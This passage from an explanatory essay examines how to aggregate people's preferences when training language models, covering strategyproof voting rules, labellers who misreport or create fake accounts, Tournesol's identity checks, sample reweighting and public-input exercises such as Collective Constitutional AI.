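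The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people can rank the answers in any order. That is plausible for unrelated options, but real answers share features. Somebody who likes short answers tends to like all of them, which rules out many rankings, so the theorem may not apply.

The worst cases also arise only under particular conditions. In step 5, the dictator hardly cares whether X or Y wins, but everyone else cares a lot. With ten participants, an equal-chance random dictatorship would choose Y nine times in ten and achieve 91% of the best welfare. It does badly only when there is a compromise that nobody ranks first, so the election in the proof needs more options than participants. With a short list, even a lottery that ignores everyone's preferences can do better than the 1/k limit. Choosing among three options with equal chances is strategyproof, and if no utilities are negative,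 it achieves at least a third of the best welfare for any number of participants. For lotteries, then, the limit is a concern for a language model with countless possible answers, but much less so for a vote on a few candidates.

The proportional algorithm of Kim and colleagues limits how much a group can gain by lying, but does not always eliminate the gain. However, if each group cares only about the probability of its favourite option, no group gains by lying about which option that is, whatever the others report.

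### A median of separately fitted vectors

Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the gain in a different way, with an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is here the scoring vector that makes a participant's recorded choices most probable. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit a scoring vector to each participant's comparisons separately.
2. Around each fitted vector, mark out a region of plausible vectors. The region shrinks as the participant makes more comparisons.
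3. Pick one vector from every region and take their coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by whichever of these medians is least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in the last step keeps the system from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. In the example with exclamation marks, the median of the true vectors is (1, 0, 0) with or without the lie, so A wins.

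The guarantees assume that the system can raise or lower the average value of any feature in its answers without affecting the others. Formally, the set of average feature values that policies can achieve must form a box. The best policy for a given set of median weights then sets each feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. With unlimited data, the algorithm therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Nobody can gain by misstating which direction they prefer, and overstating how much they care has no effect.

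Without the box, participants can manipulate the median. Suppose the only answers are A, with features (1, 0), and B, with features (0, 1), and three participants have the vectors (2, 1), (0, 4) and (5, 3). The coordinate-wise median is (2, 3), so B wins. The first participant prefers A and can make it win by reporting (5, 1), which changes the median to (5, 3). Features of real answers often constrain each other in this way. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very detailed.

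With limited data, estimation errors create a small incentive to lie even if the box assumption holds. Let d be the number of features and n the number of comparisons per participant. With probability at least 1 − δ, participant i gains at most

C × κ(i) × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κ(i) is large if participant i's comparisons provide little information about some of the achievable policies. Participants can't change κ(i) by lying, because it depends only on which pairs the developers show them. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the limit. The constant C grows exponentially with the highest score an answer can have, because near-certain choices reveal little about how strong a preference is.

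The second bound concerns average welfare. With high probability, it falls short of the best achievable level by at most

C₁ × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, for the participant whose data cover it worst. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimation error. The second term grows with k, so if the number of participants rises tenfold, each of them must make about 100 times as many comparisons to keep it at the same level. The same bound holds if participants exaggerate in the one way that might pay, which is to report their true direction on every feature but overstate its strength. This only makes it less likely that an estimation error reverses their vote.

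The first term is less reassuring than it looks, because the proof in the paper's first version treats the median as approaching the mean as more people take part, which is true of symmetric preferences but not of skewed ones. In the ten-person example, suppose again that A's six supporters each gain 1 from getting their way and B's four supporters each gain 2. On a feature that separates B from A, six people have a weight of −1 and four have a weight of 2, so the median is −1 and the mean is 0.2. A thousand copies of this group would have the same median and mean, so the algorithm would still choose A, the option with lower total welfare.

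*Truthful Univariate Estimators* studies how to estimate a population's average from people who each want the estimate to be close to their own value. It shows that even for symmetric distributions, the median has a higher expected squared error than some other strategyproof estimators.

### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues get exact strategyproofness by considering a different set of decisions. Their system answers many queries, each a choice between two options, and a person's welfare is their average gain over the queries. Under voting by query, everyone votes for the option they prefer on each query. An extra vote for an option never lowers its probability of being chosen, and a unanimous vote decides the query.

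Nobody can gain by lying, because a vote affects only the query it concerns, and voting for the option they like less can't make the one they prefer more likely. The rule is anonymous if it counts all votes equally. A majority vote on each query does this, and so does a lottery in which each option's probability equals its share of the votes.

The 1/k limit doesn't apply here because people can't rank the possible results in every order. Suppose one query offers A or B and another offers C or D. Someone whose favourite combination is A with C must rank B with D last. The box assumption has a similar effect, with features in place of queries. In both cases, the system can decide each query or feature separately, and a vote gives only a direction.

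This limits how well the result applies to language models, which usually have far more than two possible answers to a prompt. If developers split a choice among three answers into three pairwise votes, the majorities can form a cycle, as in the 23-voter election. The system also needs everyone's vote on queries that nobody has labelled. It would have to predict those votes from fitted scoring vectors, which would reintroduce the estimation errors that Wojtowicz and colleagues leave out.

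They also give a general test for strategyproofness. A rule passes if, for each participant, the other people's reports determine a menu of possible results and the rule always picks the participant's favourite from that menu. Under majority voting with ten people, if the other nine are split five to four in favour of A, the tenth person's menu contains a win for A and a tie. If they are split six to three, it contains only a win for A. Nobody has explicitly described all the strategyproof lotteries, so there may be better ones than those now known.

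### One model that acts like a lottery

Random dictatorship gives the same expected welfare as voting by query when each option's probability equals its share of the votes. Developers could implement random dictatorship directly by training a model for each participant and drawing one at random for every query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single fixed model can match the average welfare this gives each participant, or come as close to it as the developers like.

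Suppose there is one feature, and six of ten people want more of it while four want less. There are two equally common queries, and the options differ by one unit of the feature in the first and two units in the second. Random dictatorship chooses the option with more of the feature 60% of the time on both queries. A Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 0.244 chooses it 56.1% of the time on the first and 62.0% on the second. Since 1 × 0.561 + 2 × 0.620 equals 3 × 0.6 up to rounding, the average amount of the feature is the same under both methods, and so is everyone's welfare.

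When labels have no noise and each person's share of them does not change from query to query, ordinary pooled training already produces a model of this kind, so it is strategyproof in that idealised case.

### When consistency counts as exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues appear to contradict that conclusion because they define honesty differently. In their model, honest participants choose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by their true scoring vectors, so someone with a mild preference for A might choose it only 60% of the time. If this person has a tenth of the weight in pooled training, their labels contribute 6 percentage points to A's probability, but would contribute 10 if they always chose A.

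Wojtowicz and colleagues agree that pooled training is open to manipulation when labels are noisy. They prove that a participant always gains by choosing as if their vector were longer. In the limit, the participant chooses the preferred option every time. This is the noise-free case, where there is nothing more to gain. The difference between the noisy and noise-free cases shrinks exponentially as people become more decisive.

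If the other 40% of this person's choices are slips, avoiding them isn't dishonest, but if they show that the preference is weak, hiding them exaggerates it. Developers who ask people to choose the better answer would presumably welcome the extra consistency, so "manipulation" seems a harsh word for it. The lie about exclamation marks is different because it requires someone to choose answers they like less.

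The two papers also have different objectives. A method that aims to maximize total welfare has to learn how strongly people feel, so they can exaggerate. Voting by query ignores strength of feeling, which removes the incentive to exaggerate but also loses that information. In the example with exclamation marks, the tenth participant could only vote for B, which would give B a 10% chance of being chosen under random dictatorship and no chance under majority rule.

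The guarantee for pooled training also disappears if developers optimise fully for high scores. With many possible answers, training can then resemble a Borda count, which is open to manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) discusses annotators' incentives to misreport under this kind of hidden Borda count.

### What ignoring strength of feeling costs

Random dictatorship can lose all the available welfare even with only two people. Suppose their vectors are (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). They have strong, opposite preferences about the first feature and the same weak preference about the second.

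| Query | First option's advantage | Person one's gain from the first option | Person two's gain from the first option | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The best policy chooses the first option on query 1 and the second on query 2, giving both people more of the feature they agree about. Under random dictatorship, the first feature decides every choice. The two people always want opposite options, so the result is a coin toss on both queries. This failure is less severe than it sounds, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to the coin toss, whereas the 1/k limit is a fraction of people's whole utility.

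They also show that the loss is small when people's vectors are close to the average vector. Losses in their four data sets ranged from 15.7% to 41.8%. They suggest these losses were limited partly because people in the kidney and food-rescue data mostly agreed on the direction of each feature and differed over its importance. Agreement on direction can't be the whole explanation, since the lottery lost more in the food-rescue data than in the Community Alignment data, where people disagree more about direction.

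The highest figure, for the Moral Machine, is also the least reliable. In a check on 200 participants, the fitted vectors correctly predicted only 60.1% of a person's remaining choices. Their average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 that predicting 50% every time would have scored.

### Paying for honest answers

Developers could also use payments to make honesty worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two approaches. The first adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant the amount by which their report reduces everyone else's total welfare. In the ten-person example, B wins by 8 to 6 when people report their true gains. If one of A's supporters claims a gain of 4 instead of 1, A wins by 9 to 8. This reduces the other nine people's total gain from 8 to 5,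 so the liar pays 3 for a gain of 1.

This makes honesty the best strategy, but only by measuring welfare in money. If a rich person and a poor person care equally about an answer, the rich person would probably pay more for it and so count for more. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

The second approach, peer prediction, pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest version pays for agreement, which can punish honest minorities. One of B's supporters would match a randomly chosen other person three times in nine by choosing B and six times in nine by choosing A. A more complex version, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks participants to predict the others' answers and rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so an honest minority can still earn money.

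Payments may also have to make people try harder. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model annotators who choose how much effort to make and whether to tell the truth. Some designers offer influence as a reward. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for rules under which honest workers gain more long-term influence or payment than dishonest ones. A system that rewards people with influence gives up equal weight to get honest reports.

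### Do people label strategically?

There is little direct evidence that people misreport their preferences to influence a model. Work on strategic labelling consists mostly of theorems and simulations, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given people a stake in a model's behaviour and then checked whether they misreported.

The closest human study is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which tested whether people can learn to compare paths through a simple grid world by a given rule. One group learned to judge a path by the rewards collected along it, and another by how far it fell short of the best possible choices. The training aimed to make people's labels fit the model that developers train on them. The study may show whether people can label by a rule that isn't their own, but its participants had nothing to gain from steering the result.

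People may also have motives that the theorems about scoring vectors leave out. Yan and Zhang (2024), in *The Human-AI Substitution game*, analyse a labeller who is paid for each label and loses the work once the model is good enough. Their result, also theoretical, is that such a person may gain by declining to label informative examples, because this slows the model's learning.

Simulations can understate how vulnerable a system is to manipulation if the simulated labellers miss profitable lies. An and Du warn of a similar problem in their review of auction rules learned by neural networks. Researchers usually test such a rule by having a computer search for profitable lies, and a weak search can make the rule look strategyproof when a stronger one would find a way to exploit it.

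Checks on label quality may not catch a strategic participant. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to decide how much weight to give their labels. This could filter out careless users, but someone who wants to promote a brand could choose the better answer whenever neither mentions the brand, earn a high weight, and then favor the brand whenever one answer mentions it. An honest user who prefers the weaker model's style would lose influence.

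## Who gets the one vote

Someone who wants a model to promote a brand can also register more accounts. Every rule that gives people equal weight treats each entry in a list of participants as a different person. In the ten-person example, B loses 6–4, but the tenth person can make B win 7–6 by voting from three extra accounts.

Correcting for prolific labellers makes extra accounts more valuable. When every comparison counts equally, it doesn't matter whether the tenth person submits 91 comparisons from one account or from 91. If the developers divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons from the same account, one account has a total weight of one, but 91 accounts with one comparison each have a total weight of 91, and B leads 94 to 6 again. Other equal-weight rules have the same weakness. An extra account gives its owner another chance of being picked in a random dictatorship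 and adds another unit of force on a geometric median. An anonymous rule ignores who sent each report, so it treats five reports from one person the same as five reports from five people.

### Voting under false names

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) discusses a worldwide online poll to choose the "New Seven Wonders of the World". Voting online required only an email address, so a person could vote again by creating another address. People could also buy extra votes, but creating an address was cheaper.

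A rule is false-name-proof if nobody benefits from voting under more than one identity. For two options, the best such rule is the unanimity rule, which elects an option if it receives all the votes and otherwise tosses a coin. A supporter of option A gains nothing from a second account. If nobody else votes for B, one vote for A is enough to elect it. If others vote only for B, one vote for A leads to a coin toss, and a second changes nothing. If both options already have votes, the coin toss happens regardless. But the rule is of little practical use, because A's chance of winning is still 50% when it leads by 100 votes to 1.

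No neutral rule can do better if nobody is ever better off not voting. This follows from conditions set out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008).

1. Suppose somebody has voted for A. A second vote for A from the same person must not raise A's chance, or that person would cast it.
2. The second vote must not lower A's chance either. It might come from another supporter of A, who would then do better to stay at home.
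3. Once A has one vote, further votes for A therefore change nothing, and the same is true of B. A result of 6–4 or 100–1 must give the same probabilities as 1–1.
4. By neutrality, those probabilities are 50% each.

The result is worse with more than two options. Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that, with some fixed probability, every neutral rule meeting the same two conditions ignores the votes and picks any option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. Even if the rule never ignores the votes, an option that everybody ranks first can win only when it is drawn. That happens two thirds of the time with three options and 2% of the time with 100, so such a rule would be of little use for choosing among a language model's possible answers.

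Restricting people's preferences doesn't help, as it did for the median, because the trouble already appears with two options.

### When extra votes cost something

The theorem assumes that extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer instead suppose that a person's first vote is free and each further vote costs c, on a scale where getting the preferred option is worth 1. The best false-name-proof rule elects any option that receives all the votes. If both options have votes, it elects the leader with probability

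1/2 + c × (lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. Each extra vote then raises an option's chance by at most c, which is no more than the vote costs.

| Lead | c = 0.15 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 65% | 55% | 51% |
| 2 votes | 80% | 60% | 52% |
| 10 votes | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 50 votes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the ten-person example, A would win 80% of the time with c = 0.15. In a large electorate, the lead is usually wide enough to remove chance from the result. Suppose c = 0.01 and each voter's preference is an independent coin toss, which makes close results as likely as possible. The lead is below 50 votes about 38% of the time with 10,000 voters, but only 4% of the time with a million. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of electing the majority's choice approaches 100% as the electorate grows.

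This result fails when voters form coalitions. If 1,000 supporters of A share the cost of one extra vote, each bears a thousandth of it, so a rule that withstands coalitions can give each vote only a tiny effect. Suppose c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of people prefer A. As the electorate grows, the best rule that withstands coalitions picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time. This finding is more relevant to a public platform, where organised campaigns are a more realistic threat than individuals casting extra votes on their own. Wagman and Conitzer also had a small cost in mind, such as the effort of solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. Such puzzles become a weaker barrier as AI improves.

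### Checking some identities

Many people would refuse to identify themselves if organisers checked everybody. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure for a majority vote between two options in which organisers check only some of the winning side. If the losing option has n votes, the organisers ask n + 1 of the accounts that voted for the winning option for proof of identity. They remove any account that doesn't respond and start again with the remaining votes.

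Suppose the tenth person votes for B from five accounts, so that B leads by eight votes to six. The organisers ask seven of B's accounts for proof. At least four of them belong to the tenth person, who can respond for only one, so B loses at least three votes and A takes the lead. A's supporters can all prove who they are, so A wins. Nobody gains from using several accounts, even though the organisers never check the side that is behind.

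Organisers can also use social networks to detect fake accounts. It is easy to create fake accounts and link them to each other, but hard to persuade strangers to link to them. A cluster of fakes therefore tends to connect to the rest of the network only through the few people who made it. Organisers can choose some trusted accounts and exclude every account that connects to them only through a handful of people. This would also exclude some real but isolated people.

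Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, assume that organisers can limit false names but not eliminate them. The aim is then to make the correct result likely and to have a statistical method for judging whether a given result is correct.

### Voting with a limited share of fake accounts

If organisers know roughly how many accounts are fake, they can allow for the worst those accounts could do. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) study votes on whether to replace the status quo with a proposal. They want two guarantees. Safety means fake accounts can't push through a change that most genuine people oppose. Liveness means genuine voters can still make a change they all want, even when every fake account votes against it.

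One rule against fake accounts adds imaginary votes for the status quo. Suppose 20 of 100 accounts are fake and every account votes. If 39 genuine people support a proposal and 41 oppose it, the fake accounts can pass it by 59 to 41. Adding 20 votes for the status quo defeats it by 61 to 59. But the fake accounts can also vote against a proposal, which then needs 61 of the 80 genuine votes, or 76%, to pass.

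This works only if fewer than a third of the accounts are fake. There must be as many imaginary votes as fake accounts, so the genuine voters may have to outvote twice the number of fake accounts. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) attributes the one-third limit to Shahaf and colleagues, and notes that they avoid earlier impossibility results by relying on the status quo.

Abstention makes the limit stricter. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can give both guarantees unless

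3 × (fake share) + 2 × (abstaining share) < 1,

where both shares are fractions of all accounts. Suppose 10 of 100 accounts are fake, 30 belong to people who don't vote, and 60 belong to people who do. The silent people might all oppose the change, so the rule has to add 40 votes for the status quo, and a proposal may need 56 of the 60 genuine votes. If those who vote are instead a random sample of the genuine people, their opinions show roughly what the silent ones think. Ten added votes are then enough, and 41 of the 60 can pass the proposal. The condition relaxes to

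3 × (fake share) + (abstaining share) < 1,

which means that fewer than a third of the accounts that vote may be fake.

Without random participation, the guarantees are impossible once half of all accounts abstain, even if none are fake. Meir and colleagues cite a budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. In the Twitter study described earlier, about 0.05% of users voted in a typical interval. An open platform with such low participation can't rely on added votes to protect the majority who don't vote, but a randomly chosen panel might.

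The method also gives up neutrality. For a language model, the status quo would be its current behaviour, so the developers' earlier choices would have an advantage in every vote.

### Tournesol

Tournesol combines several of these defences. Volunteers on the platform compare two YouTube videos and choose the one that algorithms should recommend more widely. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes how the platform first decided who counted as a person. Contributors confirmed an email address, and the platform verified their accounts if the address came from a domain on a list kept by hand. The list included the Swiss university EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. It excluded Gmail and personal domains, where one person could create many addresses.

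Hoang and colleagues call this solution "highly imperfect", because fake accounts could still get through and most potential contributors had no suitable address. The lack of suitable addresses seems the worse problem for a system built on equal votes. Trusted addresses usually come from universities or established organisations, so the check favours their members. Unverified contributors could still compare videos, but in the 2021 design their comparisons affected only their own recommendations.

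Vouching was meant to let more people vote. Verified contributors could declare that another account belonged to a real person with no other account, and an account with enough vouches would count as verified. *Tournesol* (2022), a later description of the platform, adds the LipschiTrust algorithm, which spreads trust through the network of vouches while limiting the damage from bad vouches.

The later design also gives partial voting rights to accounts with little or no trust. On each video, the platform limits the total it gives these accounts to a small allowance plus a fraction of what trusted contributors hold. On a video with many trusted raters, fake accounts can therefore have only a limited share of the vote, however many there are. A fixed fraction for each account wouldn't be safe, since 1,000 fake accounts with a tenth of a vote each would hold 100 votes.

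By August 2023, over 7,000 Tournesol contributors had made more than 137,000 comparisons of over 27,000 videos. That is an average of about 20 comparisons per person, but the number probably varied widely, as it did in 2021, when a few people had supplied most of the ratings and most people had supplied very few. The project has continued since then, with an update to its browser extension in November 2025.

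The scoring rule limits active contributors separately on each video. In the 2021 version, a contributor who had compared a video R times pulled on its score with a strength of

R / (3 + R).

One comparison gives 25% of full strength, three give 50% and nine give 75%. Nobody can reach full strength, so a person who compares one video hundreds of times has little more influence on it than someone who compares it 20 times. The video's overall score is a regularised median, which further limits one person's influence when there are few raters.

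This is a weaker form of equality than "one voter, one unit force" suggests. Somebody who compares 500 videos influences 500 scores, while somebody who compares two influences only two. The limit on active users also gives people more reason to create extra accounts. Nine comparisons of a video have a total strength of 0.75 if they come from one account, but 2.25 if they come from nine. This is part of the reason Tournesol needs its identity checks.

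### People who are absent

Even if every fake account were removed, the people who joined might not be representative. Hoang and colleagues expected young men who are comfortable with technology to be overrepresented on Tournesol, and they considered giving more voting power to people from underrepresented communities. They also considered giving experts more voting power on technical topics, which could favour a different set of people.

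Who takes part can change what a model learns. In their study of content moderation, Lerner and colleagues asked annotators whether it would be unfair to delete only one of two similar comments about different groups. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for annotators whose education ended with high school as for those with a bachelor's degree, and 0.81 times as high for political independents as for Democrats. A panel made up mostly of Democrats with degrees would therefore produce a somewhat different standard from a panel that resembled the country, even if every member had one vote.

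Random sampling gives every member of a population equal weight on average if each is equally likely to be selected, everyone selected takes part, and all participants count equally. With a sample of 1,000 people, the result for a yes-or-no question is within about three percentage points of the population's view 95% of the time. But organisers need a list of the population to draw from, and many of the people they select will decline.

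More often, developers take whoever is available and reweight them afterwards. Each labeller's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 100 labellers choose between A and B:

| Group | Share of population | Labellers | Prefer A | Weight per labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 40% | 80 | 70% | 0.5 |
| Without a degree | 60% | 20 | 30% | 3 |

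With one vote per labeller, A wins with 62%. Reweighting the votes to match the population, where 40% of people have degrees, gives A 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%, so B wins. Each labeller without a degree then counts as much as six labellers with degrees. Giving each labeller equal weight therefore produces a different winner from giving each person in the population equal weight.

Reweighting costs precision, because more than half of the result now depends on 20 people. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

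(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 100² / 200 = 50, so half of the sample's information is lost. The standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for 100 labellers in the right proportions. With an estimate of 46%, the developers can't be confident that B is ahead. Recruiting 40 more people without degrees would improve the estimate more than any formula.

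The method also assumes that the people who took part resemble the members of their group who did not. Twenty people without degrees who do online labelling work may differ from people without degrees who never would. Very small groups are even harder to represent. Lerner and colleagues' study of 1,000 annotators had only 12 non-binary participants, too few to include in the analysis of gender. If developers rely on what people report about themselves, reweighting also gives people a new reason to lie. In the example, a fake account that claims no degree gets six times the weight of one that claims a degree.

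Lerner and colleagues tested an alternative, equal weight per group, by training a separate classifier on each group's judgements and combining the classifiers with equal weights. The combination predicted the judgements of people who belong to several groups better than a single classifier that weighted every annotation equally. Equal weight per group may be a good way to stop the largest group from dominating, but, like equal weights for hospitals of different sizes, it gives each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one.

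### Public input on how AI models behave

AI companies have run a few exercises that ask the public, instead of hired labellers, how a model should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran one called Collective Constitutional AI. Its roughly 1,000 participants, recruited to resemble the US adult population, proposed and voted on the 75 principles that Sana and colleagues later used to compare models.

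Although the organisers selected individual people, the count gave a special role to groups. Participants voted through Polis, a program that sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote. It measures "group-aware consensus" roughly by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. Suppose there are groups of 800 and 200 people:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everybody | Product |
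|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Two | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

Statement one wins on a headcount, but statement two wins under group-aware consensus, which gives the small group as much say as the large one. Each member of the small group therefore has about four times as much influence as a member of the large one. This protects minorities that are large and distinct enough for the program to detect, but not people whose views don't form a group.

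OpenAI's collective alignment project, which published its results in August 2025, gave people a more advisory role. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and used the disagreements to propose changes. The company then decided which changes to adopt, so no voting rule determined how much any participant's ranking counted.
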